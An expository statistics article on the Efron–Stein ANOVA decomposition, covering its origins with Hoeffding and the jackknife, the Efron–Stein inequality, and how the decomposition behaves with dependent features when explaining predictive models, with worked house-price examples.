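# The Efron–Stein ANOVA decomposition with dependent variables, and its use in explaining predictive models

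## Functions of random features and what it means to explain them

The Efron–Stein decomposition expresses a function of several random variables as the sum of a constant, one function of each variable alone, and one function of each combination of two or more variables. It is a form of analysis of variance (ANOVA), also called the functional ANOVA or the Hoeffding decomposition. Efron and Stein (1981) used it in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* to study the jackknife, which estimates how much a statistic varies by recomputing it with one observation left out at a time. Their theorem applies to independent variables that share one distribution. Statisticians later extended the decomposition to dependent variables in more than one way.

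Dependence matters because much of the current interest in the decomposition comes from people who want to explain predictive models. These models learn from records of houses, patients or borrowers, and Owen and Prieur (2016) point out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that independent variables are extremely rare in observational data. When the variables are dependent, the terms of the decomposition still sum exactly to the function, but they overlap and change their meaning.

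### A model and its random inputs

A predictive model is a function f that takes the values of some features and returns a number. For example, f might take the floor area and number of rooms of a house and return a price. The function is deterministic, so the same house always gets the same price. But if someone picks a house at random in a town, its floor area X_1 and number of rooms X_2 are random variables, and so is the prediction f(X_1, X_2). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the town has only four kinds of house.

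| Floor area | Rooms | Predicted price (thousand euros) | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 2 | 200 | 45% |
| 60 m² | 4 | 220 | 5% |
| 120 m² | 2 | 340 | 5% |
| 120 m² | 4 | 400 | 45% |

The expectation of a random variable, written E, is its average weighted by probability. For the predicted price it is 0.45 × 200 + 0.05 × 220 + 0.05 × 340 + 0.45 × 400 = 298. The variance is the expected squared distance from that average, which is 9,396 in this town. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 97.

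Two features are independent when the value of one carries no information about the other. House size and number of rooms are dependent in this town, because 90 percent of the large houses have four rooms, compared with 10 percent of the small ones. Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the covariance (the expected product of their deviations from their averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations, and here it is 0.8. Independent features always have correlation zero, but dependent features can too. For example, the correlation would be zero if large houses had the same average number of rooms as small ones but a wider spread.

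A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Solovev and Pröllochs (2021), in *Integrating Floor Plans into Hedonic Models for Rent Price Appraisal*, collected listings of Berlin rental flats and found a correlation of 0.81 between size and number of rooms. The average flat had 71 m² and 2.4 rooms. A straight-line fit to their figures gives about 3.2 rooms for a flat of 98 m², which is one standard deviation larger.

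Bailey, Lindquist and Rachev (2025), in *Evaluating Factor Contributions for Sold Homes*, found the same pattern in three American cities, where the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms both correlate strongly with living area. They refitted their price model leaving out one feature at a time. Without living area, the share of price variation the model explained fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the city. Without the number of bedrooms, it fell by less than half a point in every city. Living area already contains most of the information in the bedroom count, so this small drop does not show that buyers are indifferent to bedrooms. The contribution assigned to bedrooms depends on how one divides what the two features share.

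### Two ways to average over the other features

If we know only that a house has 120 m², f's average prediction for it depends on which room counts we average over.

The conditional mean uses the houses that really have 120 m². For a set S of features,

m_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction among cases whose features in S have the values x_S. Nine in ten large houses have four rooms, so the result is 0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 400 = 394.

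The marginal mean, also known as partial dependence, is

E[f(x_S, X_-S)],

where X_-S stands for all the features outside S. It holds the features in S at the given values and lets the others vary as they do in the whole population, without regard to S. Half of all houses in the town have four rooms, so the marginal mean for 120 m² is 0.5 × 340 + 0.5 × 400 = 370.

The gap between the marginal and conditional means is much wider for rooms. Going from two rooms to four raises the marginal mean by 40, from 270 to 310, and the conditional mean by 168, from 214 to 382. In the model, though, two extra rooms add only 20 to the price of a small house and 60 to the price of a large one. Most of the 168 arises because houses with four rooms are usually large. If all four kinds of house were equally common, the features would be independent and the two means would be equal, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and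 colleagues (2024) prove in general for independent features in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

Each average has a known defect. The chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook also uses living area and number of rooms as its example. Suppose f depends only on the number of rooms. The conditional mean still rises with living area, because bigger houses have more rooms. The marginal mean avoids this, but its value at 30 m² is computed by setting every house in the data to 30 m², even those with ten rooms, so the average includes predictions for houses that hardly exist.

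Researchers disagree about which defect is worse. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the conditional mean for correlated features, arguing that it treats correlations as causal effects. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) also favours the marginal mean, and compares the two on functions simple enough that the correct credit can be calculated. On the other side, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, object to mixing features from different cases, which can produce impossible ones, such as a person who finished high school before being born. No training data supports a model's output for such a person. They also want a method to be able to credit a feature the model did not use, such as a defendant's race, when it is associated with features the model did use.

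They also doubt that comparing the methods' results could show which one is right, since nobody knows the true attributions to score them against. That seems right, and it weakens the test on simple functions, because calculating credit from the formula for f already assumes that only the formula counts. An engineer who wants to know what f does with its inputs has reason to use the marginal mean. The conditional mean suits someone who wants to know what they can learn about the prediction from a feature in a real population.

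### Splitting a function into terms

A decomposition writes f as a sum with one term f_S for every set S of features. With two features,

f(x_1, x_2) = f_∅ + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_12(x_1, x_2).

Here f_∅ is a constant, f_1 and f_2 are main effects, and f_12 is the interaction, which depends on both features together. The number of terms doubles with each added feature, so three features give eight terms and twenty give more than a million.

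The terms are not yet determined, because the same f has infinitely many decompositions. For any constant and any functions f_1 and f_2, we can make the sum equal f by defining f_12 as the remainder. For example, the main effect of rooms could add a million euros to the predicted price of every four-room house, as long as the interaction subtracted the same amount. Even in a model without interactions, we can add a constant to one main effect and subtract it from another. An explanation in these terms therefore needs a rule that picks one decomposition.

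Mase and colleagues put the usual rule in words: do not attribute to a set of features what a smaller set inside it can explain, and then average over all the other features. Applied step by step with conditional means, it gives

f_∅ = E[f(X)]

f_1 = m_1 − f_∅

f_2 = m_2 − f_∅

f_12 = f − m_1 − m_2 + f_∅.

The plus sign at the end of the last line comes from inclusion–exclusion, the counting principle by which one adds back whatever one has subtracted twice. Both m_1 and m_2 contain the overall average. Subtracting both removes it twice, so it has to return once. For any number of features the same bookkeeping yields the Efron–Stein formula,

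f_S = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) m_T,

where |S| is the number of features in S and the subsets include the empty set and S itself. The signs alternate with the size of T.

One can apply the same procedure to marginal means instead, as *GRANITE* (2026) does when it states the decomposition for independent features. For the large house with four rooms, whose predicted price is 400, the two versions give the following results.

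| Term | From conditional means | From marginal means |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 298 | 298 |
| Floor area | +96 | +72 |
| Rooms | +84 | +12 |
| Interaction | −78 | +18 |
| Sum | 400 | 400 |

The terms in both columns add up exactly to f, but this is no evidence that they mean anything, because the averages cancel when the four lines of the recipe are added, whatever their values. In the conditional column, the two main effects largely count the same fact, that this is a big house and big houses have many rooms, and the interaction of −78 corrects for the double counting. A reader who took the −78 for a property of the model would conclude that size and rooms make each other less valuable, but in the model extra rooms are worth more in a large house.

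In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, a study of a popular tool for explaining predictions, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) define the terms using conditional means, show that they sum to f(x), and note that independence allows them to be read as ANOVA effects. They can also be read this way when the features are dependent, if the averages are computed as if the features were independent, by drawing each one separately. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents both the standard functional ANOVA and a generalized version for dependent features, each of which gives a unique decomposition under its own assumptions.

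### Orthogonal terms and variances that add

Two terms are orthogonal when the expectation of their product, E[f_S(X) f_T(X)], is zero. The variance of a sum of two random variables is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. Every term except the constant has mean zero, so the covariance of two such terms is the expectation of their product. If every pair of terms is orthogonal, then, as in Pythagoras' theorem, the variance of f is the sum of the variances of its terms, and each term has a definite share of the total.

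Independence guarantees this. The main effects f_1 and f_2 depend on separate independent features, so the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, which is zero. The interaction takes one more step. Fix the floor area at x_1 and average f_12 over the houses of that size. The result is

m_1(x_1) − m_1(x_1) − E[m_2(X_2) | X_1 = x_1] + f_∅.

If the features are independent, the average of m_2 is f_∅ whatever the floor area, so the whole expression is zero. The interaction therefore averages to zero at every floor area, and so does its product with f_1. If the features are dependent, the average of m_2 can change with x_1, so this step of the argument fails.

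If the town's four kinds of house were equally common, the average price would be 290, the floor-area term plus or minus 80, the rooms term plus or minus 20, and the interaction plus or minus 10. The variances of these terms would be 6,400, 400 and 100, which add up to 6,900, the variance of the predicted price. Floor area would account for 93 percent of it. With the real shares and the conditional means, the two main effects have variances of 9,216 and 7,056, which add up to 16,272, while the variance of the predicted price is only 9,396. Percentages calculated from these numbers would add up to more than 100 even without the interaction.

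### Explaining one prediction and explaining variation

The column of terms for the large house explains one prediction by accounting for the difference between the average price of 298 and the predicted 400. Mase and colleagues call this a local explanation, and it is the kind a loan applicant wants after a refusal. Getting a single number per feature also requires dividing up the interaction, most often with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players.

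A global explanation describes why predictions differ across the population of houses and how much of that variation is associated with each feature. It is based on the variances of the terms in the decomposition. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish both local and global explanations from measures of how much a feature improves predictive accuracy, which require the true outcomes as well as f. The refitting by Bailey and colleagues measured this improvement in accuracy.

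A feature can matter greatly in one case and hardly at all across the population. Being on the water may account for a good part of a house's price. But in Denver and Phoenix, removing the waterfront feature changed the explained share of variation by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Global explanations also change with the population, even when the model stays fixed. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with measles. A person who is not exposed has no risk of catching it, an exposed person without immunity has a 90 percent risk, and an exposed person with immunity has a 3 percent risk. Suppose these risks are the same in two populations, and exposure and immunity are independent in each. If 5 percent of people are exposed and 5 percent are immune, exposure accounts for about 95 percent of the variance in risk. If 95 percent are exposed and 95 percent are immune, immunity accounts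 for about 94 percent of the variance and exposure for less than 1 percent.

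## 1948–1982: Hoeffding's decomposition and the jackknife of Efron and Stein

In the measles example, the variance of the risk splits cleanly because exposure and immunity are independent. Statisticians worked out this independent case first, without predictive models in mind. The function they split was a statistic, a number such as an average or a correlation, whose inputs were the observations in a sample.

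### Hoeffding's averages over subsets

The decomposition goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 article *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, as *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes. Hoeffding's statistics are computed by applying a function of a few observations to every subset of that size in the sample and averaging the results. The sample variance is one example, because it equals the average of (X_i − X_j)²/2 over all pairs of observations.

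Hoeffding wanted to show that such averages are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The central limit theorem guarantees this for a sum of many independent variables, but the terms in these averages are dependent because the pairs overlap. Hoeffding therefore compared the statistic with the sum of its main effects, which contains one function of each observation. These functions are independent, so the central limit theorem applies to their sum.

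The interactions remain, but their share of the variance shrinks as the sample grows. For the sample variance of n draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the share is exactly 1/n, which is 10 percent with ten draws and 1 percent with a hundred.

### Tukey's jackknife

The standard error of a statistic is its standard deviation over repeated samples, and researchers use it to judge how far to trust the statistic. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of their number, but this formula does not work for a median or a correlation.

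The jackknife is a substitute that works the same way for almost any statistic. In 1949, the British statistician Maurice Quenouille introduced the idea of leaving out observations to estimate bias, the amount by which a statistic is wrong on average. Jackknife estimates of variance came nearly a decade later (*Make the most of what you have*, 2025). In *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, Efron and Gong (1983) credit them to John Tukey, who proposed them in 1958.

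Let t_(i) be the value of the statistic without observation i, and t_(·) the average of these n values. Tukey's estimate of the variance is

((n − 1)/n) × sum over i of (t_(i) − t_(·))²,

and its square root is the jackknife standard error. For an average, leaving out one observation moves the result by 1/(n − 1) of that observation's distance from the average, and the formula reduces to the usual one.

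Efron and Gong use the average admission-test score and average undergraduate grade of the students who entered each of 15 American law schools in 1973. The correlation between the two averages is 0.776. Leaving out one school at a time gives 15 correlations between 0.731 and 0.893, from which the formula yields a standard error of 0.143. One school with high grades and a low test score contributes 63 percent of the sum of squares. Efron's bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the data, gives a standard error of 0.127.

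Each recomputed value uses n − 1 observations, so the sum of squares estimates the variance of the statistic in a sample of n − 1. The factor (n − 1)/n converts this to an estimate for a sample of n. The conversion is exact for an average, whose variance is inversely proportional to the sample size.

Efron and Stein concluded that the jackknife estimate tends to be too high on average. They proved this for the sum without the factor, as an estimate of the variance in a sample of n − 1. No such theorem can hold for every statistic when the factor is included. For example, a statistic might be defined to equal 0 whenever the sample size is odd. In a sample of even size, all the recomputed values would then be 0, and so would the jackknife estimate, whatever the true variance.

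### The terms for any number of variables

Efron and Stein's proof begins by decomposing the statistic. Let f be a finite-variance function of independent variables X_1, ..., X_d. As with two features, the constant is f_∅ = E[f(X)], the main effects are f_i = m_i − f_∅, and the pair terms are f_ij = m_ij − m_i − m_j + f_∅. A conditional mean is the estimate of f with the smallest expected squared error given only the variables it conditions on, and each term is what remains of that estimate after subtracting the terms that involve fewer of those variables.

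Larger sets follow the same rule. The term f_S equals m_S minus the terms of all the strict subsets of S. For three variables this gives

f_123 = m_123 − m_12 − m_13 − m_23 + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 − f_∅,

and for any set it gives the Efron–Stein formula,

f_S = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) m_T.

The formula obeys the rule if the terms f_T, summed over every subset T of S including S itself, add up to m_S. When we insert the formula into this sum, each conditional mean m_U appears once for every T that contains U and lies within S, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the size of T. If S has r elements outside U, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^r. This is zero unless r = 0, which happens only when U = S, so only m_S remains.

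The partial sums therefore equal the conditional means, as Gur, Lifshitz and Liu (2021) also note in *Hypercontractivity on High Dimensional Expanders*. If S contains all the variables, m_S is f, so the terms add up to f. This argument does not require the variables to be independent.

### What independence adds

If two features are independent, their interaction averages to zero over either one at every value of the other. More generally, averaging a term f_S of any size over any one of its variables, with the others held fixed, gives zero.

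The reason is that, for any variable i in S, the subsets of S form pairs, each made up of a set T without i and the same set with i added. The terms m_T and m_(T and i) have opposite signs in the Efron–Stein formula. Averaging m_(T and i) over X_i gives m_T, because X_i is independent of the other variables, so each pair cancels.

Orthogonality follows in one step. Two different sets S and T always differ in at least one variable. Say that i belongs to S and not to T. Hold all the other variables fixed and average the product f_S f_T over X_i. The factor f_T does not change, f_S averages to zero, and so the product averages to zero as well. Every pair of terms is therefore orthogonal, and

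Var(f) = sum over all non-empty sets S of Var(f_S).

The same property makes the decomposition unique. Suppose another set of terms adds up to f, and each term depends only on its own variables and averages to zero over each of them. Taking the conditional mean given X_S removes every term with a variable outside S and leaves the others unchanged, so the terms for subsets of S must add up to m_S. These equations determine the terms one after another, starting from the constant, and the result is the Efron–Stein formula.

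A small example is f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, where X_1 and X_2 are independent standard normal variables. The grand mean is 0 because each term has mean 0. The main effects are X_1 and X_2, and the interaction is X_1X_2. Each of these three terms has variance 1, so f has variance 3.

### Counting terms in the jackknife

Now let the function be a statistic t of n − 1 observations, which are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that t is symmetric, so that the order of the observations makes no difference. Then the interaction between the first two observations is the same function as the interaction between any other two, and likewise for larger groups. All terms of order k, meaning terms for k observations, have the same variance, s_k. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, there are C(n − 1, k) such terms, and since variances add,

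Var(t) = sum over k of C(n − 1, k) s_k.

The jackknife estimate for this variance uses one more observation, n in all, and computes t from each of the n possible samples of n − 1. It is J, the sum over i of (t_(i) − t_(·))². For any n numbers, the sum of squared deviations from their average equals the sum of all squared differences between pairs, divided by n. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and by symmetry every pair has the same expected squared difference. Hence

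E[J] = ((n − 1)/2) × E[(t_(1) − t_(2))²].

The values t_(1) and t_(2) share all the observations except the first two. When we subtract one from the other, the terms that involve only shared observations cancel, leaving the terms of t_(1) that contain observation 2 and the terms of t_(2) that contain observation 1. A term of order k that contains observation 2 also contains k − 1 of the n − 2 shared observations, so t_(1) has C(n − 2, k − 1) such terms. Likewise, t_(2) has C(n − 2, k − 1) terms of order k that contain observation 1.

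All the remaining terms are orthogonal, so their variances add. The expected squared difference is twice the sum over k of C(n − 2, k − 1) s_k, and

E[J] = sum over k of (n − 1) C(n − 2, k − 1) s_k = sum over k of k C(n − 1, k) s_k.

The last step uses the identity (n − 1) C(n − 2, k − 1) = k C(n − 1, k). Both sides count the ways to choose a committee of k people from n − 1 and appoint one of them chair. The left side picks the chair first, and the right side picks the committee first.

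A term of order k counts once in the true variance and k times in the expected estimate, because it changes whenever any one of its k observations drops out. The bias is the sum over k of (k − 1) C(n − 1, k) s_k, which is never negative. It is zero only if the statistic has no interactions, as with an average.

### The squared mean

The smallest interesting case is the squared mean of two standard normal observations, ((X_1 + X_2)/2)². The jackknife needs a third observation, so n = 3. The square expands to (X_1² + X_2² + 2X_1X_2)/4 and has a grand mean of 0.5. The table's entries follow from this expansion and the fact that the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2.

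| Terms | Number | Variance of each | Share of true variance | Times counted | Share of expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects, (X_i² − 1)/4 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Interaction, X_1X_2/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | | 0.75 |

On average, then, the jackknife estimate is 50 percent too high, and this relative bias grows with the sample size. For the squared mean of m standard normal observations, the expected estimate is (2m − 1)/m times the true variance, a factor that approaches 2 as m grows.

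This happens because the true mean is zero. The square is flat around zero, so a single observation has little effect and nearly all the variation comes from pairs. If the observations have a true mean of 1 instead, the squared mean changes almost in proportion to each of them. With 20 such observations, the true variance is 0.205, the expected estimate is 0.210, and the bias is about 2 percent. Hoeffding's normal approximation also fails when the true mean is zero, because the main effects do not come to dominate and the distribution of the squared mean stays skewed however large the sample.

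In a simulation reported by Efron and Gong, the jackknife overestimated the variance on average, although it underestimated the standard error. They drew samples of 15 from a normal distribution and computed the 25 percent trimmed mean, an average that ignores the extremes of the sample. The jackknife standard error averaged 0.280, while the true one was 0.286. The theorem, however, is about the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The standard error estimates had a standard deviation of 0.084 across samples, so their squares averaged 0.280² + 0.084² = 0.0855, which is more than the true variance of 0.0818.

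In a second experiment, with a skewed distribution, the corresponding figures are 0.0574 and 0.0538. The excess is 5 percent in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second. Differences this small could be partly simulation noise, and they apply to the version with the factor (n − 1)/n, but they are in the direction that Efron and Stein described.

### The Efron–Stein inequality

The count also works for functions that are not symmetric, including predictive models, as long as the variables are independent. Suppose we know the value of every variable except X_i. Our best estimate of f is then its average over X_i. Averaging over X_i removes exactly the terms that contain i and leaves the others as they are, so the error of the estimate is

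f − E[f | all variables except X_i] = sum of f_S over all sets S that contain i.

By orthogonality, the expected square of this error is the sum of Var(f_S) over the same sets. Call it V_i. If we now add up V_1, ..., V_d, a main effect enters once, a pair interaction enters twice, and in general Var(f_S) enters |S| times. The total cannot be smaller than the variance of f, which counts each term once. This is the Efron–Stein inequality:

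Var(f) ≤ V_1 + V_2 + ... + V_d.

The two sides are equal only if f has no interactions.

Each V_i is the expected squared error in guessing the model's output from every variable except X_i. The model stays fixed, whereas Bailey and colleagues, in their experiments, refitted their price model without the feature. V_i divided by Var(f) is the total Sobol' index of X_i, a standard measure of importance for independent features.

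In the same town, the four kinds of house are equally common. Two-room houses have prices of 200 or 340, with a variance of 4,900, and four-room houses have prices of 220 or 400, with a variance of 8,100. V for floor area is the average of these variances, 6,500. The variance is 100 among small houses and 900 among large ones, so V for rooms is 500. The bound is the sum of the two V values, 7,000. It exceeds the variance of the price, 6,900, by 100 because it counts the variance of the interaction twice.

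For f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2 with independent standard normals, the bound is looser. Given X_2 = x_2, f equals X_1(1 + x_2) + x_2, which has variance (1 + x_2)², and this averages to 2 over X_2. The same holds with the variables exchanged, so the bound is 4, while the variance of f is 3.

The sum of the variances of the main effects is a lower bound on the variance of the whole function, because the main effects together cannot have more variance than the function itself. This bound is 6,800 in the town example and 2 in the normal example. *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (Bousquet and Houdré, 2019) derives both the upper and lower bounds and then closes the gap between them. It builds on earlier work by Houdré on jackknifing the jackknife, which estimates the bias from the effect of changing two variables at once, then three, and so on.

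The first of the new quantities counts each term of the decomposition once for every pair of variables in it, the second counts it once for every triple, and so on. Subtracting the pair count from the jackknife total, adding the triple count and continuing to alternate leaves each term counted exactly once, so the full sum equals the variance. The normal example has one pair and no triple, so the variance is 4 − 1 = 3. Stopping early gives a result that is too high after an addition and too low after a subtraction, or exact if there are no higher terms. Each extra step needs many more evaluations of f, so the exact version is mainly of theoretical use when there are many variables.

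### Karlin and Rinott, and Steele

Efron and Stein proved their theorem for symmetric statistics of identically distributed observations. Predictive models do not meet these conditions, since features such as floor area and number of rooms are different quantities and affect the price in different ways. Samuel Karlin and Yosef Rinott published *Applications of ANOVA Type Decompositions for Comparisons of Conditional Variance Statistics Including Jackknife Estimates* the next year. Bousquet and Houdré cite it for the general decomposition, in which the function need not be symmetric and the independent variables need not share a distribution.

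Efron and Stein had already noted this generality in a comment in their own article, according to *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025). The 2025 paper uses the decomposition to bound the variance of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random subsample of s out of n independent observations. An interaction among k observations can affect a tree only if all k are in its subsample. Averaging over all possible subsamples multiplies the variance from terms of order k by the probability of this event, which is at most s/n. So if each tree uses a tenth of the data, the forest has at most a tenth of the variance of a single tree.

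The "conditional variance statistics" in Karlin and Rinott's title are quantities such as V_i, which measure the variance that remains while some variables stay fixed. When the variables are independent, the decomposition lets us compare these quantities by counting terms. If we leave out a group of variables, the mean squared error in predicting f is the sum of the variances of all terms that contain at least one member of the group. A term with two members of the group enters this sum once, but adding up the separate V_i counts it twice. The error from leaving out the group is therefore at most the sum of its members' V_i.

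*Neyman Jackknife* (2026) applies this identity to randomised experiments in which one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome, as with a vaccine. The random variables are the treatment assignments, and the method removes random groups of them and predicts the result from the rest. On average, its variance estimate may be too large but never too small, because no prediction can have a smaller expected squared error than the conditional mean, and the decomposition counts every term at least once on average. Overestimating the variance is usually the safer error for a researcher reporting an effect.

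Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, gave the inequality a form that is easier to use, for any function, symmetric or not. For each i, let f_i′ be the value of f after we replace X_i with a fresh, independent draw and keep everything else. Then

Var(f) ≤ ½ × sum over i of E[(f − f_i′)²].

The right-hand side is the same bound as before. The expected squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity is twice its variance, so half of each expected squared difference equals V_i. This form is easier to use in practice because one needs to know only how much f can change when one input changes, without computing any averages.

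Textbooks usually call Steele's version the Efron–Stein inequality, according to a comment in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Efron_Stein_Inequality*. The theory contains a computer-checked proof of the inequality.

*Make the most of what you have* uses Steele's form to explain why the jackknife can estimate error without fresh draws. The paper studies algorithms that use random vectors to approximate calculations with large matrices. If an approximation uses k − 1 of k random vectors, the remaining vector is an independent draw that can replace any of the others. Replacing vector j with the remaining vector gives the same approximation as leaving vector j out of the full set. The differences between leave-one-out values are therefore Steele's differences.

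Steele applied the inequality to the longest common subsequence of two random strings, the longest sequence of letters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Neither its length nor the variance of its length has a simple formula. But changing one letter in one string changes the length by at most 1, since removing that letter from the subsequence leaves a common subsequence one letter shorter.

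The Efron–Stein inequality can be applied to the longest common subsequence of two strings of n letters, where each letter is independently A or B with equal probability. Redrawing a letter changes it half the time, and changing one letter alters the length of the subsequence by at most 1, so the expected squared change in length is at most ½. There are 2n letters, so the inequality bounds the variance of the length by ½ × 2n × ½ = n/2, without calculating any term of the decomposition. For strings of 1,000 letters, the standard deviation is at most about 22, while the subsequence is roughly 800 letters long.

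A bound on the variance still allows occasional large deviations. In *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method*, Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003) proved an exponential version of the Efron–Stein inequality, which limits how often a function takes values far from its average.

The basic form is also still in use. In *The power of time reversal in Hamiltonian property testing*, Allen, Caro and colleagues (2026) applied it to quantum algorithms that check whether an unknown physical system evolves in a specified way. They compared a system in which nothing happens with one governed by many independent random numbers, and bounded how well an algorithm can tell them apart by adding up the effect of each random number. Earlier methods added up the effect of each use of the system and could not distinguish running it forwards from running it backwards. With the new bound, Allen and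 colleagues proved that an algorithm that can only run the system forwards needs far more time to reach the same precision than one that can also run it backwards.

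## What the 1981 formula gives when variables are dependent

Efron and Stein assumed independent variables, but their formula contains only conditional means, so it can also be applied to dependent variables such as floor area and number of rooms. The terms still add up exactly to f, their formula is explicit, and the conditional means determine them uniquely. But orthogonality is lost, along with the clean split of the variance and the Efron–Stein inequality. The formula can also give an interaction to an additive function, meaning a sum of functions of single features.

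### The exact sum

The terms add up to f whatever the distribution of the features, because the proof uses only the alternating signs in the Efron–Stein formula. With three features, for example, m_1 has a plus sign in f_1 and f_123 and a minus sign in f_12 and f_13, so it cancels. Every other conditional mean cancels too, except m_123, which is f itself.

*Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (2016) first derives the cancellation, and only then assumes that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, to show that the terms are uncorrelated.

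The terms would add up to the model's output even if we replaced the conditional means with other quantities. *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest* (2023) proves that we can assign almost any quantity to each set of features, as long as we assign the model's output to the full set. For example, the predicted price of the large house with four rooms is 400. If we replace its conditional mean given floor area, 394, with 1,000, and its conditional mean given rooms, 382, with 0, the main effects become +702 and −298 and the interaction becomes −302. Together with the constant of 298, they still add up to 400. Fumagalli and colleagues trace the cancellation to Möbius inversion, a theorem about sums over subsets that Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964.

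The terms for all subsets of a set of variables still add up to the conditional mean of the output given that set. For example, f_∅ + f_1 is still the best guess of the output for someone who knows only X_1. No other collection of terms has this property for every set. Each term except the constant also still has mean zero, because every conditional mean averages to f_∅ and these averages cancel in the alternating sum.

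When the variables are independent, the same terms also follow from a different requirement, that each term average to zero over any one of its variables while the others stay fixed. When the variables are dependent, the Efron–Stein formula still meets the requirement on partial sums but generally fails the one on zero averages.

### Where the proof of orthogonality breaks

The proof of orthogonality relied on pairs of conditional means, one for a subset T of S and one for T plus a feature i, that cancel when averaged over X_i. When the features are dependent, averaging over X_i with the others fixed means using the distribution of X_i given their values. The pair in which T is all of S except i still cancels. Averaging m_S over X_i gives m_T, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging in one. For any smaller T, the pair need not cancel, because the average uses the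 distribution of X_i given all the other features in S, whereas m_T uses its distribution given only those in T.

With two features, the average of the interaction at a given value of X_1 is therefore f_∅ minus the average of m_2 at that value. In the town, m_2 is 214 for houses with two rooms and 382 for houses with four. Nine in ten large houses have four rooms, so m_2 averages 365.2 among large houses. The overall average is 298, so the interaction averages −67.2 among large houses and +67.2 among small ones. The floor-area term is +96 for large houses and −96 for small ones, so the two terms are negatively correlated.

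Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, express the same step through repeated averaging. They take the conditional mean of f given a set B of features, then the conditional mean of the result given another set A. If the features are independent, the result is the conditional mean of f given the features that A and B share, and the two averages can be swapped. They prove that, as long as the features do not determine one another exactly, the averages can be swapped for all pairs of sets only if the features are independent.

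### The sum of two correlated features

The simplest case is f = X_1 + X_2, where both features are standard normal variables with correlation r. Among cases with X_1 = x_1, the average of X_2 is r x_1, so m_1 = x_1 + r x_1. The same holds with the features exchanged, and the formula gives

f_∅ = 0

f_1 = (1 + r) x_1

f_2 = (1 + r) x_2

f_12 = −r (x_1 + x_2).

The function has no interaction in the ordinary sense, because raising x_1 by one adds one to f whatever x_2 is. But whenever r is not zero, the formula gives an interaction term, which is itself a sum of a function of x_1 and a function of x_2. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024) require that the decomposition of an additive function have no interaction terms, and they reject the formula in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* because of an example like this one.

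Owen and Prieur work out the case with arbitrary coefficients. If f = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, the main effect of x_1 is (b_1 + b_2 r) x_1 and the interaction is −b_2 r x_1 − b_1 r x_2. They call this decomposition the Stone–Hooker ANOVA, which can confuse readers because its terms do not meet the orthogonality condition that Charles Stone and Giles Hooker imposed for dependent features.

At r = 0.5, each main effect is 1.5 times its feature and has a variance of 2.25. The interaction is −0.5 times f, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of f, or 0.75. The three variances add up to 5.25, but the variance of f is 3 because the covariances contribute −2.25. The two main effects have a covariance of 1.125 with each other, and each has a covariance of −1.125 with the interaction. These covariances add up to −1.125, and each counts twice in the variance of a sum.

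| Correlation r | Variance of each main effect | Variance of the interaction | Sum of the three variances | Contribution of covariances | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 5.25 | −2.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 3.08 | 10.30 | −6.50 | 3.8 |

The sum of the variances is 1 + r + r² times the variance of f. This is too large when r is positive and too small when r is negative, so an analyst cannot assume the error has a particular direction.

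Applying the alternating sum to the variances of the conditional means instead gives shares that do add up. At r = 0.5 these variances are 2.25 for m_1, 2.25 for m_2 and 3 for f, so the pieces are 2.25, 2.25 and 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5. They add up to 3, the variance of f, but the interaction would account for −50 percent of it. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these pieces are the variances of the terms when features are independent, and that covariances distort them when features are dependent. Here the interaction's piece is its own variance of 0.75 plus a covariance contribution of −2.25.

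Dependence can also make a feature's total Sobol' index smaller than its main-effect index. Here the main effect of X_1 has 2.25/3 = 75 percent of the variance of f, but the total index of X_1, which measures the error in predicting f without X_1, is 25 percent. With independent features, the total index is never smaller, because it includes the main effect and any interactions.

### A feature that the function does not use

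Now let f = X_1 and keep X_2 as a second feature that plays no part in the function. The average of X_1 among cases with X_2 = x_2 is r x_2, so the terms are

f_1 = x_1

f_2 = r x_2

f_12 = −r x_2.

The formula gives X_2 a main effect, and the interaction cancels it exactly. The interaction does not depend on x_1. With marginal means, the terms for X_2 and for the pair would both be zero.

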